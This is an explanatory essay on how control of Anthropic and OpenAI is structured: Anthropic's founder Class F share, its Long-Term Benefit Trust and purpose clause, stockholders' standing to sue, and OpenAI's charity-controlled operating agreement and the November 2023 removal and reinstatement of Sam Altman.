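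A majority of the co-founders decides how to use the share's votes, so four people can control the general vote while all seven remain. The majority is counted among the continuing founders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so two would be enough if only three remained. When the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the Class A vote, and ordinary investors can then affect the result. The share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the co-founders for 90 days.

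Founders of technology companies often keep control after going public. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders usually hold extra votes through shares they own, and lose votes as they sell. At Anthropic, a co-founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the controlling vote, which fits with the pledges to donate most of that stock. Each co-founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price. Giving away 80% would leave each with about $4 billion in stock, and so with a much smaller but still strong financial interest in the company's success.

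The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports, citing two people, that the Class F share was meant to help insulate the founders from outside stockholders' pressure. When a board delays a risky model, this protection matters more than the purpose clause. The clause helps directors win a lawsuit they would probably have won anyway. The Class F share prevents angry investors from voting out the directors whom stockholders elect, and the trust chooses the rest.

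It also shuts out investors who want more caution. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Meta for years resisted stockholder activists who tried to raise policy questions about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Anthropic stockholders could propose a similar resolution on AI safety, but it would fail if the founders voted against it.

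### Who can change the clause

The founders' 50.1% of the vote is enough to meet the stockholder majority that Delaware's default rule requires for changing the purpose clause, without any public votes. An outsider who bought every Class A share still could not change the clause if the founders objected. This prevents the outcome Dammann feared, in which a raider buys control and abandons the mission.

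The protection depends on the founders' continued commitment, because the public stockholders could not outvote them if they came to prefer a weaker clause. The founders would still need the approval of the board, and the trust elects most of its members. A certificate can also require further votes on particular changes. Stokel-Walker notes that changing Anthropic's structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. Mowshowitz instead emphasizes that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust.

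Anthropic has also planned for the time after the founders. When the Class F share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms slow down a takeover because a buyer cannot replace all the directors elected by stockholders at one meeting. Even if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". However, someone would still have to enforce those provisions in court, where the balancing duty is weak. Without the Class F share, a majority of ordinary voting stock could also provide stockholder approval, one of the two approvals an amendment needs.

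### From $35 billion to $2 million

The public offering greatly increased the number of people who can sue over the balancing duty, but it did not strengthen the duty. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They closed the first day 17% higher, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

If Anthropic had reached that value without listing its shares, plaintiffs would have needed 2% of the stock:

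- 2% of $1.75 trillion is $35 billion, or about 360 million shares at the first day's closing price of about $97.
- Each co-founder owned about 240 million shares, so even a co-founder could not have sued alone.

For a listed company, Delaware accepts stock worth $2 million when that is less than 2%:

- At the offer price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares.
- At the first day's closing price, it is about 20,600 shares, because the required number falls as the price rises.

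Listing reduced the value of stock that plaintiffs need to sue by a factor of 17,500. Plaintiffs can also combine their holdings, so a hundred people with $20,000 of stock each would qualify. Employees who object to a release have no right to sue as employees, but they can sue as stockholders if they own enough shares. The trust would need other stock or other plaintiffs to meet the threshold, because its one Class T share has no economic rights and does not trade on an exchange.

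A plaintiff who sues on the company's behalf must have owned stock when the challenged decision was made, so someone who first bought shares in the offering cannot bring such a claim over a model that Anthropic released in 2025.

### Why the suit would still be hard to win

Suppose Anthropic releases a profitable model despite a serious warning from its safety staff, and an investor with $2 million of stock sues. The investor must first connect the release to the board. If managers approved it without a board vote, the investor would have to argue that the directors supervised them badly, and Delaware courts rarely accept such claims.

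If the directors did decide, the investor's best argument would be that they had not informed themselves about the danger. That argument would be much weaker if the board's safety and risk committee had read the warning and reported on it to the other directors. The committee's members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. Under Delaware's statute, the investor could not establish a conflict of interest in balancing merely by showing that two directors, the chief executive Dario Amodei and the president Daniela Amodei, each own Anthropic stock worth about $20 billion.

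The investor would then have to show that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the release. Anthropic has argued publicly for years that its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success pays for them. A judge could find this argument unpersuasive and still conclude that a sensible person could believe it. The investor would also have difficulty proving that the release harmed the "long term benefit of humanity", since the harm might be years away and the directors could point to medical or scientific gains.

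A victory might not change much. The court could order the board to reconsider, but the trust and the founders would still choose its directors.

The same $2 million would also let an investor sue for the opposite reason. If the board withheld the model, stockholders could claim that it had given no real weight to their financial interests, one of the three interests that directors must balance. They would face the same lenient review, and Anthropic would point to its warning that its decisions might hurt the share price. Still, investors who want more profit have a stronger motive to pay for a lawsuit, as the investors in MPower did, and they can show a loss in dollars. A lower threshold may help such investors more often than it helps anyone who wants to enforce the mission.

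### The critics and the company's case

Experts who spoke to Ortutay doubted that the mission would hold up under commercial pressure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She suggested that competition, including from open Chinese models with fewer restrictions, might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their guardrails. She also said that people in Silicon Valley really think their work is good for humanity, and worried that someone immersed in that world might not ask the right questions about how to measure a public benefit.

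Kreps's second worry is harder to answer for a clause like Anthropic's. A duty about reasons can be enforced against directors who ignore the mission and leave evidence of doing so, but not against directors who study the question, honestly conclude that a release will benefit humanity, and are wrong. Because Anthropic's board chooses how to measure the benefit, its mistakes could also affect the evidence against it.

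Anthropic bases the case for its structure on AI's effects on the general public. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but the public cannot charge it for the risks that AI imposes on them. Anthropic argues that the larger these effects are, the less one should trust the usual rules of corporate governance, and that law and social norms have not caught up with AI. It sees no conflict between mission and profit in most daily decisions. The lawyers' article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports the founders' belief that a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The special arrangements are meant for extreme events, when being first to market might matter less than checking a model for catastrophic risks.

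On this view, founder control is an advantage. Anthropic told investors that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and a board that must make an unpopular decision quickly is better off without a stockholder revolt. The argument depends on the founders' judgment, and the purpose clause gives outsiders little basis to challenge them if they judge badly. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, thinks publicity helps somewhat. He told Ortutay that a listed company faces many more questions and has reason to answer them to keep investors' trust. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as the formal mechanisms.

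Anthropic wrote that public benefit status was not enough to address the problems it foresaw, because directors would still answer only to stockholders. It therefore created a stockholder with no financial stake and gave it the power to choose directors.

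## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is an Anthropic stockholder with up to five trustees, who elect most of the company's directors and have no share in its profits. Because the trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, they have less reason than investors to replace a cautious board. This makes it safer for directors to use the freedom that a permissive clause gives them.

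The trust changes who chooses the directors but not their legal duties. A director elected by the trustees must balance the same three interests as every other director, is subject to the same lenient review, and has no duty to follow the trustees' instructions.

### A purpose in place of beneficiaries

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. The LTBT's trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, who helped to design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described this aim in a 2023 article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate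 Governance.

This is nearly the balance that Delaware law asks of the directors, and it is just as open-ended.

The trust's power comes from its single Class T share. It held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. The trustees cannot sell the share. Lichtenberg points out that it has no expiration date, unlike the founders' Class F share. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

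Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees now serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in 2026, Anthropic wrote that trustees hold no equity in the company and are paid only for their time and service. The other trustees at the time of the October filing were Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

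The trust's fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left it in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who owns no stock in the company could still have an interest in working there later.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees comes from AI safety research, although Anthropic listed that field first when it told investors what expertise trustees should have. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that leaving such consequential decisions to five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

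### The seventh director

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Ortutay describes how they are divided after the public offering:

- The trust elects three directors and can remove them on its own.
- Other stockholders elect three directors, and the founders' votes normally decide the result.
- The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to both the appointment and any removal.

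The four seats that press accounts attribute to the trust include the seventh seat. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, but the consent rule is an important exception.

The founders will probably control the nominating committee, which can reject the trust's choice of director. KSL carried a Reuters report that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, would sit on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but a founder may serve on Anthropic's committee because the trust controls most of the board, which makes Anthropic an exempt "controlled company".

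As long as the trustees and the founders agree, this makes no difference. If they disagree, the trustees can replace three directors and need a fourth vote to win. They cannot remove the seventh director without the committee, and the committee cannot install a replacement whom the trustees have not nominated. Whoever holds the seat is fairly safe from removal by either side and decides any three-to-three split. This might favor someone with independent judgment, or someone bland enough for both sides to accept.

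An empty seat can matter just as much. Before the offering, the certificate gave the trust four seats without the consent rule. Trust-appointed directors first became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, but they lost that majority in May when one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trustees had still not replaced him when loops described the board in early October. They had elected three of the six sitting directors, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive break ties.

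### What trustees must do and what they may do

Most of the trustees' powers are optional. The trustees may elect and remove directors, advise the company's leaders, and request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse such a request to protect confidential customer information, for example, or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

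The trustees have fewer obligations. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, they must use their powers for the trust's purpose and consult the company on certain key matters. Before choosing a new trustee, they must consider the views of the directors and the chief executive. The lawyers mention no event, such as a failed safety test, that would oblige the trustees to replace a director. The duty to serve the purpose concerns the trustees' reasons for acting, so a breach is as hard to prove as a breach of any other duty of that kind. The duties to consult mainly let the company state its views.

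The trustees cannot decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's filing expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the directors have to remove them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has explicit authority to halt a release.

Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain major steps. The examples in loops are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. The warning gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but not a vote of their own.

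If Anthropic's safety staff objected to a model that management planned to release in three weeks, the trustees could ask to see the staff's report and urge the board to wait. If the board refused, the trustees could elect three new directors, who would have to read the evidence, reach their own judgment and persuade at least one colleague. This could easily take longer than three weeks. The power to elect directors is better suited to changing a board that has ignored several warnings, or to making directors listen because they know the trustees can replace them.

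### A $175 billion ticket to court

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so its founding agreement can name people who may. Anthropic publicly filed the Long-Term Benefit Trust's agreement in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the trustees, the company and the founders' company that holds the Class F share each have the right to enforce the agreement.

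Outside stockholders have that right only if they hold, alone or as a group, at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the Class F share and any shares that trustees own. They must have held that much continuously for at least a year and must keep it throughout the lawsuit.

Ten percent of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, is $175 billion. The real figure is different because the agreement counts votes, while the valuation counts every share with a claim on the company's value:

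- Class N shares add to the company's value but generally carry no votes. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which it set up for donations and other support for its mission, holds about 5% of the company in this class. Leaving out those shares alone lowers the figure to about $166 billion.
- If a fifth of all shares were Class N, 10% of the votes would cost about $140 billion.
- The cost rises and falls with the share price.

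A stockholder with $2 million of stock can sue Anthropic's directors over the balancing duty. For comparison, the seven co-founders' Class A shares were together worth about $163 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading.

The other conditions make the test even harder to meet. Amazon and Google have large stakes, but most of their shares are Class N, which don't count toward the required 10% of votes. Investors who first bought shares in the offering cannot qualify before November 2027. A group that assembles the required stake could lose its case if one member sells. Sharma points out that these limits apply only to enforcing the trust, so stockholders keep any other claims they have.

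In practice, insiders would have to bring the case. The founders could challenge trustees who had strayed from the trust's purpose, but that purpose includes the pursuit of profit, so they might sue because the trustees were too cautious. Any suit by the company would be brought through its board and managers, whom the trust is supposed to check. A dissenting trustee would be the most natural defender of the mission, if one trustee can act alone, but the other trustees would vote within a year on whether to reappoint that trustee.

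Even a successful suit could stop a dangerous model only indirectly. The agreement governs how the trustees use their powers, so a court might order them to carry out their duties, but they would still have to act through the board.

### Who can overrule the trustees

The 2023 article describes three ways to make a material change to the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree to it.
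- The trustees and the directors can agree to it, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders can make the change without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers call the stockholders' power to act alone "a kind of failsafe". Trustees who choose their own successors might become incompetent or pursue a private cause, and without this power investors would have little protection. The required supermajority was to grow as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful, so that the commitment would be harder to undo when it mattered more.

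Zach Stein-Perlman, who had obtained Anthropic's earlier certificates, doubted the whole arrangement because of the same power. In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. He wrote that the company had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

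This argument depended heavily on the size of the supermajority. If two-thirds of the votes were enough, a few large investors might be able to remove the trust's powers, but if 95% were required, almost any sizable holder could block this. Stein-Perlman later found an older certificate that set the threshold at 85% of the general voting power, with an alternative route through separate votes of preferred stock. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he thought this matched Anthropic's public description poorly and suggested that the company might have meant terms in the trust agreement.

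The certificate of September 2026 supported that suspicion. In it, loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several classes, so any way around the trustees had to be in the agreement that was still secret. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's. According to the paper, the key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. This power could protect against bad trustees, but it could also let impatient investors remove a constraint on them.

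If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, the offering gave the founders and employees, acting together, the power to overrule the trust. An outside investor who wants faster growth now has much less chance of removing the trustees, which answers part of Stein-Perlman's objection. But the trust is also supposed to check the people who run Anthropic, and they can overrule it if their own staff agree. The employees know the technology well and may care about safety, but many also own stock whose value depends on the company's growth.

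### When the trust must approve a risk report

The trustees have their most direct say over a model through the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for assessing and limiting its models' risks. Under the policy, the company prepares risk reports. Sharma explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the assessment and the resulting plans for development or release are adequate.

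Both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with other companies. For example, Anthropic might argue that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' systems will unavoidably create much of the same danger.

This is a good place to require a second opinion. Any developer in a race can argue that rivals will do the dangerous thing anyway, and that argument gets easier to make as the race speeds up. It also suits a company that wants to release a product, so people with no stake in the revenue are better placed to judge it.

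The approval rule is a duty about conduct, so deciding when it applies is harder than proving a breach. A report might give five reasons for going ahead, only one of them a comparison to rivals, and someone must decide whether the report relies "heavily" on that comparison. If management makes that decision, it can affect whether the trustees get a vote. Sharma advises investors to ask who ensures that Anthropic obtains the required approvals, and how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust.

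The rule is also legally weak, because Anthropic can revise the policy on its own. If managers released a model without the approval, the trustees could complain to the board and replace three directors. A stockholder could cite the breach as evidence that the directors were uninformed, but would still have to win under the lenient standard courts apply to the balancing duty.

### The promise to pause

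Anthropic made a more important change to the policy in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, that critics cited this decision against the company.

The commitments were in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic could drop them without amending its certificate or asking its stockholders. If they had been in the certificate, then for as long as they remained there, a stockholder could have asked a court to stop a breach.

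Little is publicly known about the trust's part in the decision. The trustees' role includes advising Anthropic's leaders on critical decisions about AI risk, so they may well have discussed the change, but that advisory role does not give them a veto. Their appointees also did not yet form a majority of the board. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, they gained that majority about two months later, when Vas Narasimhan was appointed on April 14.

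If the trustees supported the change, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic judged that the promise was no longer worth keeping. There were serious arguments for that view, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if its rivals continue. If the trustees opposed the change, they failed to prevent it. Either way, the trust did not preserve the company's best-known safety promise, and its structure did not guarantee that it would. The trustees' job is to see that Anthropic balances profit and mission responsibly, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that requires a promise to pause even if rivals do not.

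A trust-elected majority might have handled the question differently. But the new directors would have had the same legal freedom to drop the commitments as the old ones, and the trustees would have had to decide whether the issue was worth a public fight with the founders.

### The designers and the doubters

Morley, Berger and Simmerman called the trust "a kind of modest experiment" and defended it as a compromise. The trustees are independent enough to disagree with management but close enough to the company to know what is happening, and the stockholders' override protects investors if the experiment goes wrong. Unlike a fixed list of safety tests, trustees can also respond to dangers that the agreement's drafters did not foresee.

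The 2026 filings made the trust agreement public, which fully resolved one of the doubters' complaints. Only days earlier, a Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), had described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. loops had also raised the possibility that a separate, unpublished voting agreement limited whom the trust could appoint. Publishing the trust agreement does not by itself resolve that concern.

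The filings partly support both sides on the trust's control of the board. The trustees have a lasting right to fill three seats, which neither the founders nor outside investors can take over in an ordinary election. But the consent rule for the seventh seat supports Gadinis's doubt that the trustees could remove a majority. Stein-Perlman was also right that others can overrule the trust, because the override still exists, though outside investors are now less likely to use it.

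He also wanted evidence that the trust would act against powerful opposition, which no filing can provide. So far the trustees' visible decisions have been appointments that Anthropic welcomed. OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on November 17, 2023. As Stokel-Walker recounts, employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar revolt if they replaced directors to stop a popular and profitable model. The employees would have votes as well as the threat to quit, and together with the founders they could overrule the trust.

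## OpenAI's operating agreement, 2019 to 2025

From 2019, OpenAI's for-profit business operated under a contract that ranked its mission above profit, which Anthropic's certificate has never done. A charity managed the business. The hardest test of the charity's power came in November 2023, when its directors dismissed Sam Altman and soon reinstated him. OpenAI gave up the contract in October 2025.

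### A business under a charity's control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised about $130 million from donors. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they thought donations could supply. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees. The partnership capped returns on these stakes, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and any excess would go to the nonprofit. It later became a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, LLC.

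Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, explained on an internet forum in 2019 why the company was not set up as a public benefit corporation (PBC): "We needed to custom-write rules". He listed a fiduciary duty to the OpenAI Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general from law professors, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, later cited his answer against the company.

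Delaware lets the parties to a partnership or LLC agreement rewrite the managers' duties, so the agreement can include all three of Brockman's rules, none of which is in the state's PBC statute. The drafters could therefore replace the duty that managers would otherwise owe investors with a duty to the mission.

The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP, the company that managed the for-profit business, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Investors and employees shared in the profits but did not choose the manager. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI announced in 2019 that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests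 might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

### The terms, one by one

The mission terms were prominent in the documents given to investors and employees. In 2019 they appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork, and they were still in a box, marked "Important", on the first page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was a company in the OpenAI group whose members included employees. OpenAI Global's agreement used the same words to rank mission and profit, and Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted them in a second letter. The mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

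The first five terms below come from the Aestas agreement. The sixth comes from OpenAI Global's agreement, as TechRepublic quotes it.

| Term | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The company "exists to advance" the nonprofit's mission of safe AGI that benefits all of humanity | Purpose | Names the goal but requires no particular act |
| The company's duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" | Mandatory | Managers must put the mission first when the two conflict |
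| The company "may never make a profit" | Warning | Investors can hardly claim later that OpenAI misled them |
| The company is "under no obligation" to make one | Permissive | Managers may forgo profit without liability to investors |
| The company may reinvest all of its cash flow "without any obligation to the Members" | Permissive | Investors cannot insist on a payout |
| Investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" | Warning | Supports the permissive terms |

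The warning that the company "may never make a profit" describes a risk and does not forbid profit. Together with the permissive terms, it protects managers from investors even more than PBC status does, because a PBC's directors must still weigh stockholders' financial interests.

Only one of the six terms is mandatory. It puts the mission above any obligation to make a profit, which is odd because the company had no such obligation under the permissive terms. The important word is therefore "duty", which the company owed only to the mission. It could sell subscriptions and sign deals with Microsoft, but its managers had to be able to justify these as ways of advancing the mission.

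That makes the term a duty about reasons, with the usual problems of proof. The same is true of a clause in the original partnership agreement, quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which required the partnership "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits". (The exempt purposes are the charitable ones that earn the nonprofit its tax exemption.)

One of the Charter's principles is closer to a duty about conduct. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. But someone at OpenAI would have to decide whether the rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI. The profit cap was much more definite, since an accountant could check whether OpenAI had obeyed it.

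### Who stood behind the duty

A charity, not its investors, controlled OpenAI's manager, and the law already required the charity's directors to serve a charitable purpose. If investors had controlled the manager, the ranking of mission over profit would have been nearly worthless, because the people with the power to enforce it would have gained from a breach.

The OpenAI nonprofit's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California, includes its certificate and bylaws. Under the 2015 certificate, the corporation exists exclusively for charitable or educational purposes and "is not organized for the private gain of any person". Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes. Its original specific purpose was to fund AI research and development for the public's benefit. OpenAI amended that purpose in April 2020, and *Not For Private Gain* quotes the new version as "to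 ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

The nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors owe their duties to this purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control such a corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The nonprofit's directors could still consider investors, because keeping them content brought in money for research, which could serve the mission. But the directors could not treat investors' returns as a goal in their own right, which a PBC's directors must do.

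Different people could enforce each layer of the structure:

- **The operating agreement.** The nonprofit could enforce it through OpenAI GP, usually without going to court, by giving the company orders or replacing its officers. Investors and employees were also parties to the contract, but a decision to put profit ahead of the mission would normally have made them richer.
- **The nonprofit's certificate.** Typically only a charity's directors and the state attorney general have standing to enforce the directors' duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Donors are a disputed case, which Elon Musk's lawsuit later tested.

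The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over the for-profit business only through the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain argued that because the board had complete control of the business, the attorneys general could make sure that the business did not subvert the mission.

Nobody else could sue, even though the Charter described OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty as owed "to humanity". When the advocacy group Public Citizen suspected after November 2023 that the for-profit business had come to control the nonprofit, it could only ask California's attorney general to investigate.

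The Aestas agreement also discouraged legal claims by the people who knew most about how OpenAI treated its mission. A departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company, or it would cancel the employee's units, including those already earned. The release covered everything up to the departure except a few matters, such as certain unpaid distributions. A departing researcher who thought that OpenAI had broken its duty to the mission would have had to give up either that claim or units that might be worth a lot of money.

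If OpenAI's managers had planned to release a model over the objections of their safety staff, the nonprofit's directors could have ordered them to stop without waiting for a stockholder vote or a court. If the directors had allowed the release, the mandatory term would have let an attorney general demand their reasons, and higher returns for investors would not have been an acceptable one. But the directors could still have given the familiar answer that the revenue would pay for safety research. A court would probably have accepted that answer if they sincerely believed it, so the term did not guarantee a cautious decision.

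### Five days in November

The board's power over the chief executive was much clearer than its duty about releases. The bylaws the nonprofit adopted in 2016 let the board remove any officer "with or without cause". The directors were the nonprofit's only members, so they elected and removed one another. Any two directors could call a special meeting on 48 hours' notice, and a majority of those present could make decisions there.

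In May 2023, Altman told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused" on its mission. On November 17, the board removed him as chief executive and as a director, and removed Brockman from the board. The directors announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, though the bylaws did not require them to give or prove a reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

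No court stopped Altman's dismissal because nobody had good legal grounds to ask one to. Altman might have had a claim for money under an employment contract, but he had no right to keep the job. Investors had signed documents that put the mission first, and they could not vote to replace the board. The legal structure worked as its designers intended, allowing directors who owed no duty to investors to make a decision that could have cost those investors billions.

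OpenAI's directors kept all their legal powers after dismissing Altman, but those powers could not stop employees from leaving. Nearly all the employees backed Altman, and they threatened to quit in large numbers and join Microsoft, which assured them that it had jobs for everyone. The directors were about to have very little left to govern. Microsoft also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and Altman had once told an interviewer that the work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to the servers.

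By November 22 the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and most of those who had removed him left the board. No court stopped this reversal either. The law allowed employees to resign, Microsoft to hire them, and directors to change their minds. An attorney general who wanted to challenge the reversal would have had to argue that the charity's purpose required the board to let the company collapse. The directors could have replied that a nonprofit controlling a company with no employees would do little to make AGI safe.

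### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a general explanation for the board's defeat. "Amoral drift" is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments under stock market pressure. The chapter argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong people when it weakened its stockholders. It had given large financial stakes to employees and to Microsoft, both of which also supplied things it could not easily replace. The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders".

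A contract can take away most of ordinary stockholders' power to sue or vote, but it cannot make a researcher come to work. Employees normally have some reason to resist an employer's pursuit of profit, since it can mean lower wages or layoffs. Skilled AI developers worry less about this because they can find another job quickly, and stock can make them millionaires. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had an immediate reason to worry about their stock, because outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and were considering valuing them at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back in charge, employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

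The chapter acknowledges that its account of the board's reasoning is speculative. OpenAI's lawyers rejected a similar accusation about employees' motives in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general replying to a petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. The lawyers wrote that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had acted for money, and no reason to doubt that the employees sincerely supported two leaders who had spent years on the mission. They added that the nonprofit had emerged stronger, with five new independent directors within months, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

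Employees had a financial motive, as the share prices show, but many may have acted because they admired Altman or distrusted a board that had explained so little. Directors who cannot keep their staff cannot use their legal powers for long, whether the staff want money or sincerely disagree about what the mission requires. The revolt may have corrected a mistake if the board was wrong about Altman.

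The remedy depends on why employees backed Altman. If they were protecting the value of their stock, a company could change how it pays people. The chapter suggests awarding more shares when the company meets safety targets, and having an outside body such as Anthropic's trust measure the results, because a board that has drifted from the mission might weaken the targets. This might work for harms that appear quickly, such as bias in a product, but it would work badly for a danger that takes ten years to appear, since such awards typically pay out after three. Another proposal is low-interest debt that turns into stock if the company abandons its mission. The company could use the money to pay staff in cash, and shareholders who pushed it to abandon the mission would risk diluting their own shares. But few investors are willing to lend on those terms. None of these measures would have saved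 the board if loyalty to Altman was the main cause.

### What OpenAI proposed to give up

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured (Fortune, 2026). That December, OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own operations. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. One reason it gave was that OpenAI's existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

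Not For Private Gain, the April 2025 letter, treated that sentence as an admission. It argued that the board could already consider investors whenever this served the mission, so the only new freedom would be to consider them when it did not. The signers included Hart, Zingales and Michael Dorff, a law professor who supports the PBC form but evidently thought it too weak for this purpose.

The letter listed six safeguards at risk:

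1. the priority of the mission over profit
2. a duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce
3. the cap on investors' profits
4. a board with an independent majority
5. the nonprofit's ownership of AGI
6. the Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a safer project

The signers argued that no amount of money could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because money could not buy it the same influence over how AGI develops. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

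OpenAI's main argument was about competition. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer ordinary stock. Meanwhile, Google was planning to spend $75 billion on AI, and Meta up to $65 billion in a single year. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies without a charitable mission would build AGI.

This argument assumes that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first. Not For Private Gain replied that OpenAI was proposing to give up the thing that most set it apart from its competitors, its legal duty to put humanity first. The reply is strong against a plan that removed both the duty and the nonprofit's control. But if OpenAI could no longer afford to build leading models, its duty would not protect anyone from the companies that could, so its difficulty in raising money was a problem for the mission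 too. The investors' objections do not show which of the old terms they minded most, but press reports pointed to the profit cap, which was the easiest safeguard to measure in dollars.

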